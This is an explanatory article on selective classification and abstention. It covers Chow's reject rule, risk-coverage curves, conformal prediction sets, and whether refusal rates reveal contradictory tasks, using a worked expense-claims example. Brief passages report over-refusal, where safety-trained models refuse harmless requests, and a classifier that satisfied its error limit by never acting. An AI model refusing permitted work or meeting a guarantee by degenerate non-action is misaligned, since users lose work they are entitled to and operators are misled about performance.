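# What an AI System's Refusals Can Reveal About a Contradictory or Misspecified Task

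## What does it mean for a system to abstain, and for its task to be contradictory?

A system abstains when it declines to answer or act on a case. An image classifier that returns "don't know" for a blurred photograph abstains, and so does a booking program that asks which of two dates its user meant. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the theory of abstention to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. The usual purpose is to avoid mistakes. A hospital, for example, would rather have a program pass a doubtful scan to a doctor than guess.

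Abstentions can also carry information. A system may decline a great many cases because the task's instructions conflict, or because the people who labelled its training examples followed incompatible rules. But there are plenty of more mundane explanations, and the number of refusals alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

### Three ways to decline

The simplest setting is a question with a fixed list of answers, such as which breed of dog a photograph shows. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024), a philosophical survey of the field, describes abstention in this setting as a response that selects none of the listed answers. A classifier that can abstain usually has two parts. The predictor proposes a label for every case, and the selector determines whether the system outputs it. In the standard design, which *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser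 and Papernot, 2025) sets out formally, the selector consists of a confidence score g and a threshold τ. The system answers case x when g(x) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise. Raising τ makes the system answer fewer cases.

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and the abstention rate is one minus coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases. If a classifier receives 1,000 scans, answers 800 and gets 40 of those wrong, its coverage is 0.8, its abstention rate is 0.2 and its selective risk is 40/800, or 0.05. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, define selective risk more generally as an expected loss, so that some errors can weigh more than others. They also note that the predictor's labels on declined cases don't affect selective risk, so a system can have a low selective risk even if all those labels are wrong.

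A conformal predictor instead returns a prediction set for each case, which lists the labels it cannot rule out. The user chooses in advance how often that set must contain the true label. This probability is called set coverage, and it is separate from the share of cases the system answers. With two possible labels, the set may hold one, both or neither. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues count only a single label as an answer and treat the other two outcomes as abstentions.

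AI agents are language models that can call software tools to send emails, edit files or move money. An agent can decline too late, so *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for abstention in agents, sets two conditions. The agent must end with an explicit refusal or a request for clarification, and it must not have carried out any of the task's critical actions, meaning the consequential steps the user asked for. An agent that cancels a flight, finds no seat for the rebooking and then reports the problem has not abstained. Nor has an agent that stops halfway without saying anything, since it may simply have failed to finish.

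That exclusion matters when calculating an abstention rate from a log, because an operator who counts every case without an output will count crashes along with deliberate refusals. Chatbot replies can also be hard to classify. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, describes partial abstention, in which a reply declines to answer but then offers a guess. Two people could therefore calculate different rates from the same transcripts.

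### Eight causes of a refusal

At least eight different things can lie behind an abstention.

- Intrinsic noise: two tumours give identical measurements, and only one is malignant.
- Unfamiliar input: a dog-breed classifier that learned from summer photographs receives a dog in the snow.
- Too little data: the same classifier has learned from four photographs of a rare breed and cannot yet separate it from similar ones.
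- Misspecified model: a program can draw only straight boundaries between classes, and the true boundary is a curve.
- Misspecified task: the photograph shows a cat, and every answer on the list is a breed of dog.
- Contradictory task: an agent must send a report to every board member and must not send it to the chair, who sits on the board.
- A rule forbidding the action: a user asks a chatbot for a stranger's home address, and its privacy policy bars an answer.
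- A fault: a bug blanks the amount on every invoice in euros, so the system declines invoices it could have settled.

Work on classifiers usually sorts abstentions into two kinds. Schuster, the source of the snow and cat examples, calls them ambiguity abstention and outlier abstention. In ambiguity abstention, more than one answer looks likely, as with the tumours. In outlier abstention, the input is too far from the training data for any answer to be safe, as with the snowy dog. A program can detect outliers from the inputs alone, but it needs labels to detect ambiguity, because ambiguity means that similar inputs have different labels.

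Either kind of abstention can have more than one cause. The cat is an outlier to the classifier, but the underlying problem is that the list of possible answers doesn't include the right one. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, use "ambiguity" for two different situations. In one, the classes overlap. In the other, the true rule lies outside the family of rules that the model can express, as with the straight boundary and the curve. More training data fixes neither problem. They add that an apparently random relation between input and label may come from a missing feature, so recording one more fact about a case might make it predictable.

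The statistical theory has no separate category for a contradictory or misspecified task. Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap between a selective classifier's performance and the ideal into five parts: noise in the labels, limits of the model family, poor ranking of cases by confidence, finite data, and a remainder for imperfect training and changes in the data. They define all five with the labels as the truth to be predicted. If two annotators followed incompatible rules, their disagreement would count as label noise.

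Schuster borrows a distinction from epistemology. A person may suspend judgement because the question has no determinate answer, or because their own evidence does not settle it. A classifier with a single "abstain" output does not distinguish between these cases, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting an abstention rate.

Refusals under a rule are another kind, and they may have nothing to do with how difficult the task is. The chatbot may decline to give the stranger's address even if the address is in its training data. Wen and colleagues therefore treat human values as a reason to abstain that is separate from the query and the model's knowledge. Faults can also come from training as well as from bugs in code. Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests because they superficially resemble dangerous ones, which researchers call over-refusal.

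### Contradictory and misspecified tasks

A task is contradictory when no possible behaviour can satisfy all its requirements. Liu and colleagues describe this as an unsatisfiable set of constraints, where "no coherent deliverable exists" however the agent interprets the user. They exclude instructions that only override a default. If a user tells an agent to ignore the usual policy and send an email anyway, the request is unusual but possible to fulfil.

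The paper's example is weaker than its definition. A traveller who is going to Paris on 20 April asks for a flight that departs from Paris on that day. This request is not necessarily contradictory, because people do land in the morning and leave in the evening. The traveller more probably wrote "from" instead of "to", in which case the task is misspecified.

A task is misspecified when a system can carry it out as stated, but the statement, the labels or the options leave out or distort what somebody wants. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, use the example "give Sarah a bonus". An agent with payroll access could obey this instruction by picking a Sarah and an amount. The instruction doesn't specify which Sarah or what amount the speaker has in mind, but it contains no contradiction.

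If the system attempts a misspecified task anyway, it may meet every stated requirement and still produce the wrong thing, possibly without anyone noticing. If it attempts a contradictory task, it has to break at least one requirement, so a complete check against the requirements would catch the failure. The repairs usually differ too. Sarah's manager has to add information, while the board's secretary has to withdraw an instruction.

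A task can also be beyond a particular system without being contradictory. For example, an agent that can read a file format but not write it cannot convert a document into that format, though another agent could.

Real instructions can be both contradictory and ambiguous. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, examined the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a user wants a paragraph for the board promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve computing costs. They compared the responses of twelve models, focusing on requests where the models diverged. Some of the document's principles directly contradicted each other in particular situations. Other passages were open to different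 readings. When three models judged whether responses complied with the document, each pair agreed only about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from how they interpreted the wording. By the strict definition, clashing values make a task contradictory only if the document demands both in full, so a clause stating which value gives way would remove the contradiction.

Neither defect is a fault in the system that refuses. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which proposes a way to check software that AI agents write, distinguishes two gaps. The requirement gap is between what people want and what the specification states, and the conformance gap is between the specification and the finished product. Testing a product against its specification can close only the conformance gap. Ambiguities and contradictions belong to the requirement gap, and the framework leaves them to human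 approval. Retraining an agent that refuses the board instruction would not help, because even a perfect agent could do no better than stop and point out the conflict. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian go further and treat a justified pause as part of an agent's competence, provided that the agent names what is missing and the pause leads to some way of resolving it.

A system that refuses a contradictory task has not necessarily recognised the contradiction, since a program that refuses everything would refuse that task too. Liu and colleagues guard against this by pairing each task on which an agent should stop with a nearly identical one on which it should act.

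### Ten thousand expense claims

A company might use a system to sort 10,000 expense claims into two groups, pay and refuse. The system was trained on the staff's past decisions. On 9,000 of the claims, it can predict the right label with probability 0.98.

The other 1,000 come from two offices, 500 from each, which labelled claims by opposite rules, so that one paid whatever the other would have refused. The system has no information about which office a claim came from. If both offices also received the same mix of claims, a taxi receipt of a given amount is labelled "pay" half the time and "refuse" the other half, and either answer is right with probability 0.5.

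These 1,000 claims are ordinary taxi receipts and hotel bills, so a selector that checks only whether an input resembles the training data won't abstain on any of them. Only a selector that uses the labels, directly or through the predictor's confidence, can do so.

The task is contradictory as the system receives it, because no rule that uses only the claim can match both offices' decisions. Adding the office to each claim would remove the conflict, so the office is the missing feature that Hendrickx and colleagues describe. Without it, however, the 1,000 claims look just as they would if a single office had decided each one by tossing a coin.

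Now take an auditor who has only the log, which records how many of the 10,000 claims the system declined. Given that abstention rate, what may the auditor infer about the task? Call the rate a. It is evidence of a contradiction only in so far as contradictory tasks produce such a rate more often than the alternatives do, so the quantity that matters is the ratio

P(a | the task is contradictory) / P(a | it is not).

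A ratio well above 1 should raise the auditor's suspicion, and a ratio of 1 should not change it. Some selectors force the ratio to 1. Schuster mentions systems that reject a fixed fraction of their inputs, such as the least certain 10%. With that selector, the log would contain 1,000 declined claims whether the two offices disagreed about everything or never disagreed.

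## What determines how often a system with a reject option abstains?

The abstention rate in the auditor's log depends on how likely the system is to be wrong on each claim and on the cut-off its operator has chosen between answering and declining. The cut-off can matter more than the claims do, because changing it can make the same classifier decline none or all of the same claims.

### Chow's rule

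Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs d. C. K. Chow gave the best policy for this situation in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). To derive it, take a single case x and let p(x) be the probability of its most likely label. If the system answers, it does best to give that label. It will then be wrong with probability 1 − p(x), so answering costs 1 − p(x) on average. Declining costs d whatever the true label is. Declining is therefore cheaper when 1 − p(x) > d, or equivalently when

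p(x) < 1 − d.

At d = 0.2, the system should answer when it is more than 80% sure and decline when it is less sure. At exactly 80%, either option will do.

With only two labels, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so if each error costs 1, abstaining is never worthwhile when it costs more than 0.5. *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) shows that when the two kinds of error have different costs, the limit is the product of those costs divided by their sum. For example, if paying a bad claim costs 4 and refusing a good one costs 1, abstaining can be worthwhile at any cost up to 4/5.

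Chow's rule depends only on which side of a threshold a label's probability falls. At d = 0.2, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the system answers whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But an estimate on the wrong side of 0.8 changes the decision, so a classifier can have a low abstention rate simply because it is overconfident. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which tests rejection rules on remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

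### The risk-coverage curve

Let s(x) be 1 if the system answers case x and 0 if it declines. Let f(x) be the predictor's label and y the true one, and let ℓ(f(x), y) be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Writing E for the average over all cases, the formulas for coverage φ and selective risk R are

φ = E[s(x)]

R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · s(x)] / φ.

The numerator is the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly. Dividing by φ converts it into a share of the answered cases. Selective risk is undefined for a system that answers nothing, because φ is then zero.

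Raising the threshold step by step gives a series of pairs (φ, R), and a plot of these pairs is the risk-coverage curve. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) reports several points on such a curve for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A conventional network with a threshold on its confidence had an error rate of 6.79% when it answered everything. Its selective risk was 2.89% at 90% coverage, 1.05% at 80%, and 0.42% at 70%. Rejecting the first tenth of the photographs therefore lowered the error rate by 3.9 percentage points, while rejecting the third tenth lowered it by only 0.63.

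*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains the reason Chow found for these diminishing returns. If the operator lowers d slightly, the cases that switch from answered to declined are those with an error probability of about d. Declining another 1% of cases therefore removes errors amounting to 0.2% of all cases when d is near 0.2, but only 0.02% when d is near 0.02. An operator who knows how the rejection rate varies with d can add up these steps to calculate the whole error rate without labels, as long as the probabilities behind the rule are correct.

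The curve also depends on the confidence score. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared two scores for one network on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. One score was the highest output of the network's final layer. The other measured how much the output varied over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. At 60% coverage, the first gave an error rate of 10% and the second gave more than 20%. To reach a 10% error rate with the second score, an operator would have had to make the same network decline many more photographs.

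### The expense claims at d = 0.2

The expense company's system is right with probability 0.98 on the 9,000 routine claims and 0.5 on the 1,000 that the two offices labelled by opposite rules. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the system answers the 9,000 and abstains on the 1,000. It makes about 180 errors, a selective risk of 180/9,000, or 2%. If it answered everything, it would make another 500 errors, for an error rate of 680/10,000, or 6.8%.

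Here the contradiction accounts for every abstention in the log, but this depends on the two offices having sent equal numbers of claims. If one office had sent 700 of the contested claims and the other 300, the system would do best to follow the rule of the office that sent more, and its probability of being right would be 0.7. With a split of 900 and 100, that probability would be 0.9.

| Source of the 1,000 claims | Highest label probability | Abstention rate | Selective risk |
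|---|---|---|---|
| Two offices, 500 and 500 | 0.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Two offices, 700 and 300 | 0.7 | 10% | 2% |
| Two offices, 900 and 100 | 0.9 | 0% | 2.8% |
| One office, tossing a coin | 0.5 | 10% | 2% |

The log looks the same for a 500/500 split and a 700/300 split. At 900/100 the abstentions disappear, although the offices' rules are as incompatible as before. The system now applies the larger office's rule to everybody and gets all 100 of the smaller office's claims wrong. Under Chow's rule, the system declines the contested claims only if the smaller office's share of them is greater than d. With d set at 0.05, it would decline the contested claims in the 900/100 split. But with d at 0.01, the threshold would be 0.99 and the system would decline all 10,000 claims, including the 9,000 that nobody disputes.

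The coin-tossing office is a more serious problem for the auditor. Its claims look just like those of the two equal offices, so the entire risk-coverage curve is the same and no choice of d can distinguish the two situations. If coin-tossing is the only other explanation, the auditor's ratio is 1 at every threshold.

Real tasks can be nearly this noisy. In *Trading via Selective Classification*, Chalkidis and Savani (2021) trained classifiers to predict whether the price of a metal, such as gold or copper, would rise or fall over the next half hour. When the classifiers had to answer every case, they were right 51% to 54% of the time. With a reject option, they answered only 37% to 63% of cases, depending on the learning method and the input data, and their accuracy rose by about one to three percentage points. The labels recorded what the price did, so they did not conflict. The classifiers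 abstained so often because half-hourly prices are very hard to predict, and because Chalkidis and Savani picked the thresholds that gave the best match between predictions and outcomes. When they added a third label for small price moves, the share of cases the classifiers answered fell to between 17% and 55%, so the list of permitted answers also affects the abstention rate.

### Three ways to set the threshold

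Chow's rule requires a price for rejection, and operators often don't have one. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver: it is hard to say what that should cost relative to a crash. Pietraszek noticed in simulations that the assumed costs had a large effect on the number of rejected cases, and proposed two alternatives that avoid them. That makes three formulations of the problem, each with its own fixed quantity:

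- In the cost-based model, the operator fixes the cost of a rejection, and the system minimises the total expected cost.
- In the bounded-improvement model, the operator fixes the highest acceptable selective risk, and the system answers as many cases as it can within that limit.
- In the bounded-coverage model, the operator fixes the lowest acceptable coverage, and the system makes the selective risk as small as possible.

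Pietraszek called the last of these "bounded-abstention", a name Franc and colleagues also adopted in the 2023 version of their paper. This model suits an operator with a limited number of human reviewers. If 1,000 claims arrive every day and the staff can check 50, the system may decline at most 5% of the claims. The bounded-improvement model suits a medical test that must reach a certain accuracy before anyone can use it.

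Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of selector, which ranks cases by expected error, answers those below a threshold and declines those above it. Cases exactly at the threshold may need a random draw. Any score that puts the cases in the right order is enough, so the selector doesn't need a full set of correct probabilities. The formulations differ in how they determine the threshold, which greatly affects the abstention rate on the expense claims.

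With a rejection cost of 0.2, the system declines all 1,000 contested claims. Suppose the company instead caps selective risk at 5%. The 9,000 routine claims produce only 180 errors, so the system can also answer 600 contested claims, chosen at random, before it reaches the cap with 480 errors in 9,600 answers. It then abstains on 4% of all claims. With the 700/300 split, it could answer everything, since 480 errors in 10,000 is 4.8%, whereas Chow's rule would still decline the whole contested group.

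The target applies to an average, so easy cases can make up for difficult ones. If the company received twice as many routine claims, the system could answer every contested claim even with the 500/500 split. It would make 860 errors in 19,000 answers, or about 4.5%. The abstention rate would fall from 4% to zero without either office changing its rule.

### When the operator fixes coverage

When the operator fixes coverage, as with Schuster's fixed-fraction systems, the abstention rate is not evidence about the task, but the threshold and the selective risk still can be. Suppose the company fixes coverage at 95% because its staff can check only 500 of the 10,000 claims. If the two offices used the same rule and the system could predict all 10,000 labels with probability 0.98, it would decline 500 ordinary claims at random, with a threshold of 0.98 and a selective risk of 2%. Because the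 two offices conflict, it instead declines 500 of the contested claims and has to answer the other 500. The abstention rate is still 5%, but the threshold drops to 0.5 and the selective risk rises to 430/9,500, or about 4.5%.

The labels have no influence on the rate because the usual procedure for fixing coverage sets the threshold without them. To obtain a coverage of c, Geifman and El-Yaniv collect confidence scores on a fresh set of examples and place the threshold at the 100(1 − c)th percentile, which is the 5th for 95% coverage. With n examples, the true coverage will be within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.4 percentage points. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes the same percentile calculation as the general practice.

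Skipping this calibration can move the rate well away from the target. When Geifman and El-Yaniv chose the conventional network's threshold on its own training images, a target of 80% coverage on CIFAR-10 produced only 68% on new images. The network was probably more confident about images it had trained on. An auditor who expected an abstention rate of 20% and found 32% might suspect a problem with the task, when the cause was a threshold set on the wrong data.

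A change in the task has to show up in a quantity the operator hasn't fixed. If the operator fixes the penalty for rejection, both coverage and selective risk can change. If the operator fixes selective risk, the auditor should look at coverage and the threshold. If the operator fixes coverage, the auditor should look at selective risk and the threshold, even when a manager imposes the coverage target after the system is already in use.

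Even the quantities the company does not fix can fail to reveal a conflict. If the company fixes coverage at 90%, the system declines the 1,000 contested claims, and its selective risk is 2%, the same as without the conflict. But the system's confidence on the declined claims is 0.5 instead of 0.98. To detect the conflict, the auditor would need a log of confidence scores as well as refusals.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

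So far the operator has known the true probabilities. In practice, an operator who wants a selective risk below 5% has to estimate it from a limited number of labelled examples, and a threshold that looks safe on those examples may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 paper offers a method for choosing a threshold with a guarantee. The operator supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target risk r*, a small permitted probability of failure δ, and m labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on. The method is a binary search:

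1. Sort the examples by confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the middle example as a trial threshold.
3. Count the examples at or above the threshold, n, and the classifier's errors among them, e.
4. Calculate an upper bound b on the true selective risk at this threshold.
5. If b is below r*, try a lower threshold, halfway down the remaining part of the list. Otherwise try a higher one, halfway up.
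6. After k = ⌈log₂ m⌉ trials, return the last threshold together with its bound.

The bound in step 4 is the error rate at which it would be very unlikely to see as few as e errors among n examples. It is the solution b of the equation

Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k.

The left-hand side is the probability of e errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. The method divides δ by k because the search tries k thresholds, and each one adds another chance that a bound fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds hold, including the one for the final threshold. This assumes the examples come from the same distribution as the cases the system will later receive.

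The guarantee itself can raise the abstention rate. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.001, k is 13, and a threshold that accepts 100 examples without error still has an error bound of about 9%. Getting the bound below 2% requires at least 469 accepted examples, also without error. A company with few labelled claims might have to decline many cases just because it cannot show that answering them is safe.

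Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with δ = 0.001. At a target risk of 2%, the abstention rate varied widely with the number of classes and the definition of an error. Their system abstained on about 15% of the test photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. A network of the same design abstained on about 79% in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. On ImageNet, one network abstained on about 77% of photographs when only its first guess counted, and on about 46% when any of its first five guesses could match the true label.

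*Learn then Test* (2021), a later method for risk control, uses the same kind of exact binomial calculation to choose a threshold. The target in its ImageNet experiment was a selective error of at most 15% with 90% probability, tested across 100 splits of the data.

Sometimes no threshold can meet the target. In that case, Geifman and El-Yaniv's search keeps raising the threshold, then returns the last one it tried and its bound, without a warning. They note that this bound can be far from the target if the confidence score ranks cases badly, but the target can be unreachable even with a perfect ranking. The expense company cannot get a selective risk of 1%, for example, because even the routine claims have an error probability of 2%. The search ends at the highest score, 0.98, which all 9,000 routine claims share. With 10,000 labelled examples and δ = 0.001, it would return a bound of about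 2.6%. The system would still decline 10% of claims, as it did under Chow's rule. An operator who looked only at the abstention rate would not know that the system had missed its target, so the log has to include the returned bound too.

### Adding a minimum action rate

Some guarantees allow a system to meet its target by always abstaining. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, found this problem in software that matches security alerts to known attack techniques. One classifier in an early training run satisfied its error limit by never handling an alert. The failure didn't recur when Li retrained the classifier with 20 different random seeds, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

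Li's limit applies to the probability that the system acts and is wrong, as a share of all cases. This is the action rate, which is Li's term for coverage, multiplied by the error rate among the cases it acts on:

P(acts and is wrong) = P(acts) × P(wrong | acts).

The product is zero if the system never acts. It is only 5% if the system acts on 500 of 10,000 claims and gets them all wrong, even though selective risk, the last factor in the equation, is then 100%. Li therefore proposes a minimum action rate in addition to the risk limit. If the product is at most 5% and the system acts on at least 80% of cases, its selective risk is at most 0.05/0.80, or 6.25%, and it handles at least 75% of all cases correctly.

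Abstention does not make the underlying predictor more accurate. Li proves that each of its errors must stay in an automated decision, go to a person, or be hidden by a looser definition of a correct answer. The expense company's predictor would make 680 errors if it answered everything. Under Chow's rule with d = 0.2, 180 of these remain in the automated decisions, and the other 500 go to the staff, along with 500 claims that the predictor would have got right. If the staff are the same two offices that wrote the conflicting labels, they will presumably disagree about these claims again.

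Li also distinguishes three causes of a low action rate. The classifier's scores may make the required rate unreachable at any single threshold, which an operator can check without labels. Otherwise, every threshold that reaches it may break the risk limit, or the calibration may have missed a suitable threshold. Telling these two causes apart requires labels. Li examined 18 combinations of language models and datasets with a minimum action rate of 50%, and found none in which the scores alone made that rate unreachable. Among the three combinations that produced the fewest correct automated decisions, the risk limit was the obstacle in two, and a better threshold would have fixed the other. This check is useful before anyone blames the task, because recalibration can fix a badly placed threshold but not a disagreement between two offices.

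*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) applies a similar idea directly to selective risk. Its method searches for a threshold that meets both a limit on selective risk and a minimum coverage. It also gives a lower bound on the system's usefulness, meaning the value of its answers minus a penalty for its abstentions. If no threshold qualifies, the method returns INFEASIBLE, which is clearly better than always returning a threshold and leaving the operator to notice the bound.

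With enough labelled claims, the expense company could use this result as a warning. Suppose it requires selective risk of at most 5% and coverage of at least 98%. If the offices agreed and the system could predict each label with probability 0.98, it could meet both conditions by answering every claim. With the offices in conflict, no selector can answer more than 96% of the claims at that risk, so the method would return INFEASIBLE. It would also return INFEASIBLE for the coin-tossing office, and might do so even for perfectly consistent labels if the sample were too small. In Yu and Liu's ImageNet tests, an older, looser way of calculating the bounds could not certify some thresholds that their method could.

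## What does a conformal predictor return when it cannot settle on one answer?

A selector's refusals all look alike in a log. A conformal predictor records slightly more, because each case it declines has a prediction set with either several labels or none. But the same claim can get either kind of set, depending on how the expense company sets up the method, so the company's auditor can't reliably sort declined claims into disputed ones (several labels) and strange ones (no labels).

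### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain with worked code. It starts from a finished classifier and a calibration set, which is a collection of labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on. The operator then takes four steps:

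1. Choose a score s(x, y) that measures how badly label y fits case x. A common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to y.
2. Calculate this score for each of the n calibration examples, using its recorded label.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q̂ is the k-th score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
4. For each new case x, return the prediction set C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q̂}, which contains every label that scores no worse than the threshold.

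With 999 calibration examples and a permitted miss rate of 5%, for example, q̂ is the 950th score. The method guarantees that set coverage is at least 1 − α:

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

The set contains the new case's true label exactly when that label's score is at most q̂. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration examples, this score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it is no higher than q̂, the k-th calibration score, is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because of how the operator chose k. When no two scores are equal, set coverage exceeds the target of 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

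The proof requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. A change of expenses policy halfway through the year would break exchangeability. Conformal martingales and adaptive conformal inference address this problem.

The proof does not require a good classifier. Suppose the company replaced its score with random numbers. At a permitted miss rate of 5%, each label would enter the set with probability 0.95, whatever the claim, so set coverage would still be 95%. With two labels, 90.25% of claims would get both and 0.25% would get neither, so the system would abstain on 90.5% of claims even if the two offices agreed about everything.

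The calibration set can also cause abstentions. At a permitted miss rate of 1%, the method needs at least 99 calibration examples. With fewer, no finite threshold can guarantee that rate, so every prediction set contains every label. Even with plenty of examples, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 examples and a 90% target, the coverage from a single calibration set is typically between 88% and 92%.

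A predictor can meet its guarantee with contradictory labels as easily as with consistent ones, as long as future claims come from the same mix of offices, so an auditor can't learn anything about the task from the fact that the guarantee is met. Any information the output contains about the task must be in the size of the sets.

### The usual reading of two labels and none

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give the standard interpretation for tasks with two labels. They call an empty set a novelty rejection, because the predictor is not confident enough in any label. They call a two-label set an ambiguity rejection, because the predictor cannot rule out either label. These match the outlier and ambiguity abstentions in Schuster's survey. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, interpret the two outcomes the same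 way, taking empty sets as a sign of atypical inputs.

There is a complication in how the two outcomes count towards the guarantee. In a two-label task, a set with both labels always contains the true one and an empty set never does. Every miss is therefore either an empty set or a wrong single answer. If the predictor misses at exactly the rate α, its selective risk is

(α − P(empty set)) / P(single label).

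*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) describes an extreme case. If the operator permits 20% misses and 20% of the sets are empty, nearly all the remaining predictions must be correct, because the empty sets already account for all the permitted misses. The number of empty sets must therefore depend partly on the permitted miss rate, not only on how unusual the inputs are.

### The expense claims at three miss rates

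For the expense claims, let the score be one minus the label's probability. Suppose the system correctly assigns probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 to the two labels of a routine claim, and 0.5 to each label of a contested one. The recorded labels then have only three possible scores, which are 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98.

| Claim and its recorded label | Score | Share of claims | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
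| Routine, likelier label | 0.02 | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Contested, either label | 0.5 | 10% | 98.2% |
| Routine, less likely label | 0.98 | 1.8% | 100% |

With a large calibration set, the threshold is the score at which the running total first reaches 1 − α.

| Permitted miss rate | Quantile needed | Threshold q̂ | Routine claims get | Contested claims get | Abstention rate | Set coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
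| 1% | 99% | 0.98 | both labels | both labels | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.5 | one label | both labels | 10% | 98.2% |
| 15% | 85% | 0.02 | one label | no label | 10% | 88.2% |

At a permitted error rate of 5%, the usual reading is right, since the contested claims get both labels and are ambiguous. At 15%, the same 1,000 claims get empty sets, although they are ordinary taxi receipts and hotel bills and the system has seen hundreds like them. An auditor who followed the usual reading would look for unfamiliar inputs. At 1%, even the 9,000 undisputed claims get both labels, because single answers on them would miss 1.8% of all claims, more than the operator permits.

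The predictor switches from returning both labels to returning none at a permitted miss rate of 11.8%, the combined share of the two higher scores in the table. A log that recorded only refusals would not change at that point. Before and after the switch, the abstention rate is 10% and the selective risk is 2%, as under Chow's rule with d = 0.2. All these figures would stay the same if one office that tosses a coin replaced the two offices.

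With a target miss rate of 5%, the prediction sets miss the correct label for only 1.8% of claims, because so many claims share a score. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe smoothed conformal predictors, which break such ties at random to get the exact miss rate. To reach 5%, a smoothed predictor has to miss on another 3.2% of claims. If it uses one random number for both labels of a claim, it gets these misses by returning empty sets for 32% of the contested claims, while the other 68% get both labels. One of two identical taxi receipts could then count as "ambiguous" and the other as "novel" because of a random draw.

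Empty sets for familiar inputs also occur in real data. If a classifier's most likely label is correct more often than the coverage target requires, including that label in every set would exceed the target. The method therefore leaves it out for the least certain cases, whose sets are then empty. In *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025) calibrated a network on CIFAR-10 with a coverage target of 90%, and its sets contained 0.9 labels on average. Roughly one image in ten must have had an empty set, although every test image belonged to one of the ten classes the network was trained to recognize.

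*Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) is closer to the expense example. It reports that on a breast-cancer dataset, almost 19% of the prediction sets were empty and none contained both labels. The model's probabilities for the empty sets were not close to 0 or 1. On a second dataset, about Parkinson's disease, the probabilities for the empty sets clustered around 0.5. The model gave the two labels similar probabilities for these patients, which would usually be read as ambiguity.

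Some implementations never return an empty set. Angelopoulos and Bates, for example, modify one of their procedures so that the set always includes the most likely label. If the expense company did this at a permitted miss rate of 15%, each contested claim would get one arbitrary label, the abstention rate would drop from 10% to zero, and the error rate would be 6.8%.

### BCOPS and unfamiliar inputs

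A score based on label probabilities is also bad at finding inputs that really are unfamiliar. The two probabilities add up to one, so at least one label always has a probability of 0.5 or more. Even a bizarre invoice therefore can't fit the labels worse than a contested taxi receipt does. It may well fit better, since classifiers are often confident about inputs far from their training data. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, illustrate this with a logistic regression that confidently assigns a distant cloud of points to one of its two classes.

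Their alternative is BCOPS, short for balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets. It uses a batch of new, unlabelled cases along with the labelled training data. For each class k, it does the following:

1. Train a classifier to tell the examples of class k from the new cases. Its output estimates f_k(x) / (f_k(x) + f_new(x)), where f_k(x) is how densely class k's examples lie around x, and f_new(x) is the same for the new cases.
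2. Compare the output for a new case with the outputs for examples of class k that this classifier has not trained on.
3. Put k in the prediction set unless the new case falls in roughly the lowest α of that ranking.

A case that looks atypical of every class gets an empty set. BCOPS splits both collections in half and scores each half with a classifier trained on the other, so that no classifier scores a case it was trained on.

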